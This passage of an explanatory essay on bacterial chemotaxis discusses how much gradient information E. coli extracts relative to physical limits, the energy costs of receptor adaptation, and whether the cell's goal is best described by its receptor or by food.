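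In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) calculated how much information an ideal cell could get about the present rate of change in the attractant aspartate by detecting every molecule that arrived, about 120,000 a second in a 1 micromolar solution. They then measured how much information CheA's activity carried about the same rate. In shallow gradients the real cell got at most about 1.4 per cent of the information available to the ideal one. In their steepest gradient it got up to 10 per cent, mainly because the ideal cell had little left to gain. Most of the noise comes from inside the cell, and even the best 5 per cent of cells probably remain well short of the limit.

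On this account, Berg and Purcell were wrong to assume that a cell has to work out the direction of the gradient during a single run. A cell can misjudge the direction on most runs and still climb, because small biases add up over many runs. Simulated cells climbed with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.15, although Berg and Purcell's condition requires more than 5.3. The level ring's controller can't make up for a wrong reading in this way if it reads the position only once.

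A similar assumption affects estimates for other species. An earlier study put a marine bacterium, *Vibrio ordalii*, within a factor of about 6 of the physical limit by treating each tenth of a second as a separate measurement. Mattingly and colleagues point out that the signal lasts for 0.45 seconds, so an ideal cell could average over longer periods. They calculate that this puts *V. ordalii* about 90 times further from the limit.

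The two studies by Mattingly's group are compatible, since a cell can lose most of the information before it reaches CheA and then waste little of what arrives. But their rates aren't directly comparable, because the 2021 rate includes information about past changes in concentration, while the 2025 rate counts only information that helps the cell judge the current change.

Endres finds the later study compelling, but has reservations about its reliance on information theory instead of detailed simulations of the chemistry. He also cites earlier work in which drift varied by only a few per cent across a wide range of noise levels, and suggests that noise may sometimes help by occasionally producing a very long run that takes a cell to new places. If so, a cell that climbed faster would not necessarily do better in the wild. The 66 per cent is the more useful of the two figures for judging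 steering, because it describes what the cell does with the information it has.

### The energy cost of a memory

Receptors keep using energy even when the concentration is constant. In 2012 G. Lan and colleagues modelled a single receptor that is either active or inactive and carries zero to four methyl groups. In the model, enzymes mostly add methyl groups to inactive receptors and remove them from active ones. If these reactions were in equilibrium, they would push the receptor's activity further from normal after a change in concentration instead of restoring it. Accurate adaptation therefore requires a constant supply of energy, which comes from a fuel molecule called SAM that also supplies the methyl groups.

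Lan and colleagues proposed that the power needed for adaptation rises with its speed and with the logarithm of its accuracy. They also tested living cells that were running out of energy in a medium with few nutrients. The cells adapted more slowly, as the model predicted, but just as accurately.

Wang, Lan and Tang (2015) solved the model exactly in *Energy dissipation in an adaptive molecular circuit* and found that the link between energy and accuracy is looser than this. If the receptor has room for four methyl groups, the error in its activity can't fall much below about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, however much energy it uses. But if each reaction runs backwards at a tenth of its forward rate, a receptor with room for eight methyl groups makes an error about 100 times smaller than one with room for four, while using almost the same power. The cell's accuracy therefore depends on the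 receptor's structure as well as its energy use.

With their parameters and the same ratio of backward to forward rates, their formula gives an energy use of about 0.03 kT a second for one receptor. This figure comes from a model and changes with the assumed rates.

Sartori, Granger and colleagues (2014), in *Thermodynamic Costs of Information Processing in Sensory Adaptation*, calculated the extra energy a receptor needs when the concentration suddenly changes. It was a little over twice the theoretical minimum for the information gained, and about a tenth of what the receptor used in the same period just to stay ready. That minimum was thus only about 5 per cent of the energy spent on sensing. It also differs from the Landauer bound, which applies to a memory that is erased by acting on it. The receptor's old record goes out of date when the concentration changes, so in their account losing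 it needs no energy, but acquiring the new one does.

All this is tiny compared with the energy needed to swim. Pulling a ball with a radius of 1 micrometre through water at the cell's speed takes about 2,000 kT a second. The Landauer bound for 0.035 bits is 0.024 kT, nearly 100,000 times less. None of these studies measured the total energy a cell spends on climbing, so we can't calculate a reliable figure for control per joule from them.

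### The cell alone, and the cell with its medium

An observer who records only CheA's activity would conclude that the cell's goal is to keep that activity constant, because it returns to the same level after the concentration rises or falls. An observer who records the number of methyl groups would not see such a return, because that number stays different for as long as the concentration does. Neither record shows the cell climbing the gradient. The observer can see that only by including the cell's position and treating the gradient as a fixed part of the surroundings.

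That treatment works only in careful experiments. *E. coli* eats aspartate, so Mattingly and colleagues kept their suspensions very thin and supplied the cells on glass with a constant flow of fresh solution. In a crowded medium, the cells eat the attractant around them and create their own gradients, which can be more than twice as steep as the steepest in the tracking experiments. The high end of the gradient then moves as the cells approach it. If nobody adds more aspartate, the cell and its medium together end up with no aspartate and no gradient, which looks more like settling than steering.

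The choice of boundary also affects whether the energy for sensing comes from inside or outside the system. In the model used by Sartori and colleagues, attractant binding to the receptor supplies most of the energy for the first, fast response, while most of the energy for adaptation comes from the cell's own fuel. If the system includes the medium, both sources are internal.

The evidence behind the main figures varies a great deal:

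| Quantity | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming speed | 22.6 micrometres per second | Measured |
| Drift in the steepest gradient | 1.7 micrometres per second | Measured |
| Information reaching CheA there | 0.035 bits per second | Calculated from measurements |
| Share of the physically available information | 1 to 10% at 1 micromolar aspartate | Measurements compared with a theoretical limit |
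| Average score after a minute | 2.6 bits | New estimate from tracking data |
| Energy to keep one receptor ready | About 0.03 kT per second | Model |
| Total energy spent on climbing | Unknown | Not measured in these studies |

The measurements of swimming, response and noise also come from different cells, because the experiments couldn't follow one cell through every test. Genetically identical bacteria vary in all three, so the assessment describes only a typical cell, put together from several groups.

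### Which goal to name

The cells' goal is better described as reaching a higher concentration of whatever binds the aspartate receptor than as finding food. The attractant in the 2021 experiments was α-methyl-aspartate, which *E. coli* can't use as food but which resembles aspartate closely enough to bind to the same receptor. An observer who expected cells to swim only towards food would have predicted no drift, and would have been wrong in all four gradients. The receptor-based description predicts the behaviour correctly for both chemicals.

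Food may still explain why the receptor exists. Chemotaxis gives bacteria an advantage where nutrients are unevenly spread, and a receptor that mistakes a laboratory chemical for aspartate would rarely be a disadvantage. But this explains how the receptor evolved, and an observer who wants to predict what a bacterium will do in the next minute needs the goal defined by the receptor. Food is also not the only possible evolutionary explanation. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* lists avoiding harmful substances and gathering in large groups among the purposes of such movement, and Mattingly and colleagues suggest that cells may have evolved to stay at peaks of concentration as well as to climb towards them.

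Even the best goal helps very little in predicting a single cell's moves. Transfer entropy also measures how much knowing the signal improves a prediction of the cell's next move, beyond what its past moves reveal. In the steepest gradient, that improvement is at most 0.035 bits a second. The average tracked path in the uniform medium lasted 7 seconds, and a path of that length in the gradient would provide at most a quarter of a bit. An observer would typically have to watch one cell for nearly five minutes to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that the cell responds to the gradient rather than ignoring it. Mattingly's group could be confident about the drift because they watched many cells.

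The rival account is the rule "tumble less often when the concentration has been rising", which is as short as the goal and predicts the same drift. Their predictions differ when someone raises the concentration everywhere at once. The rule predicts longer runs in every direction, although no direction leads to more attractant. The goal predicts this only if the observer adds that the cell mistakes the rise for progress. The cells on glass showed the first part of that response, since CheA's activity dropped even though the cells stayed in place.
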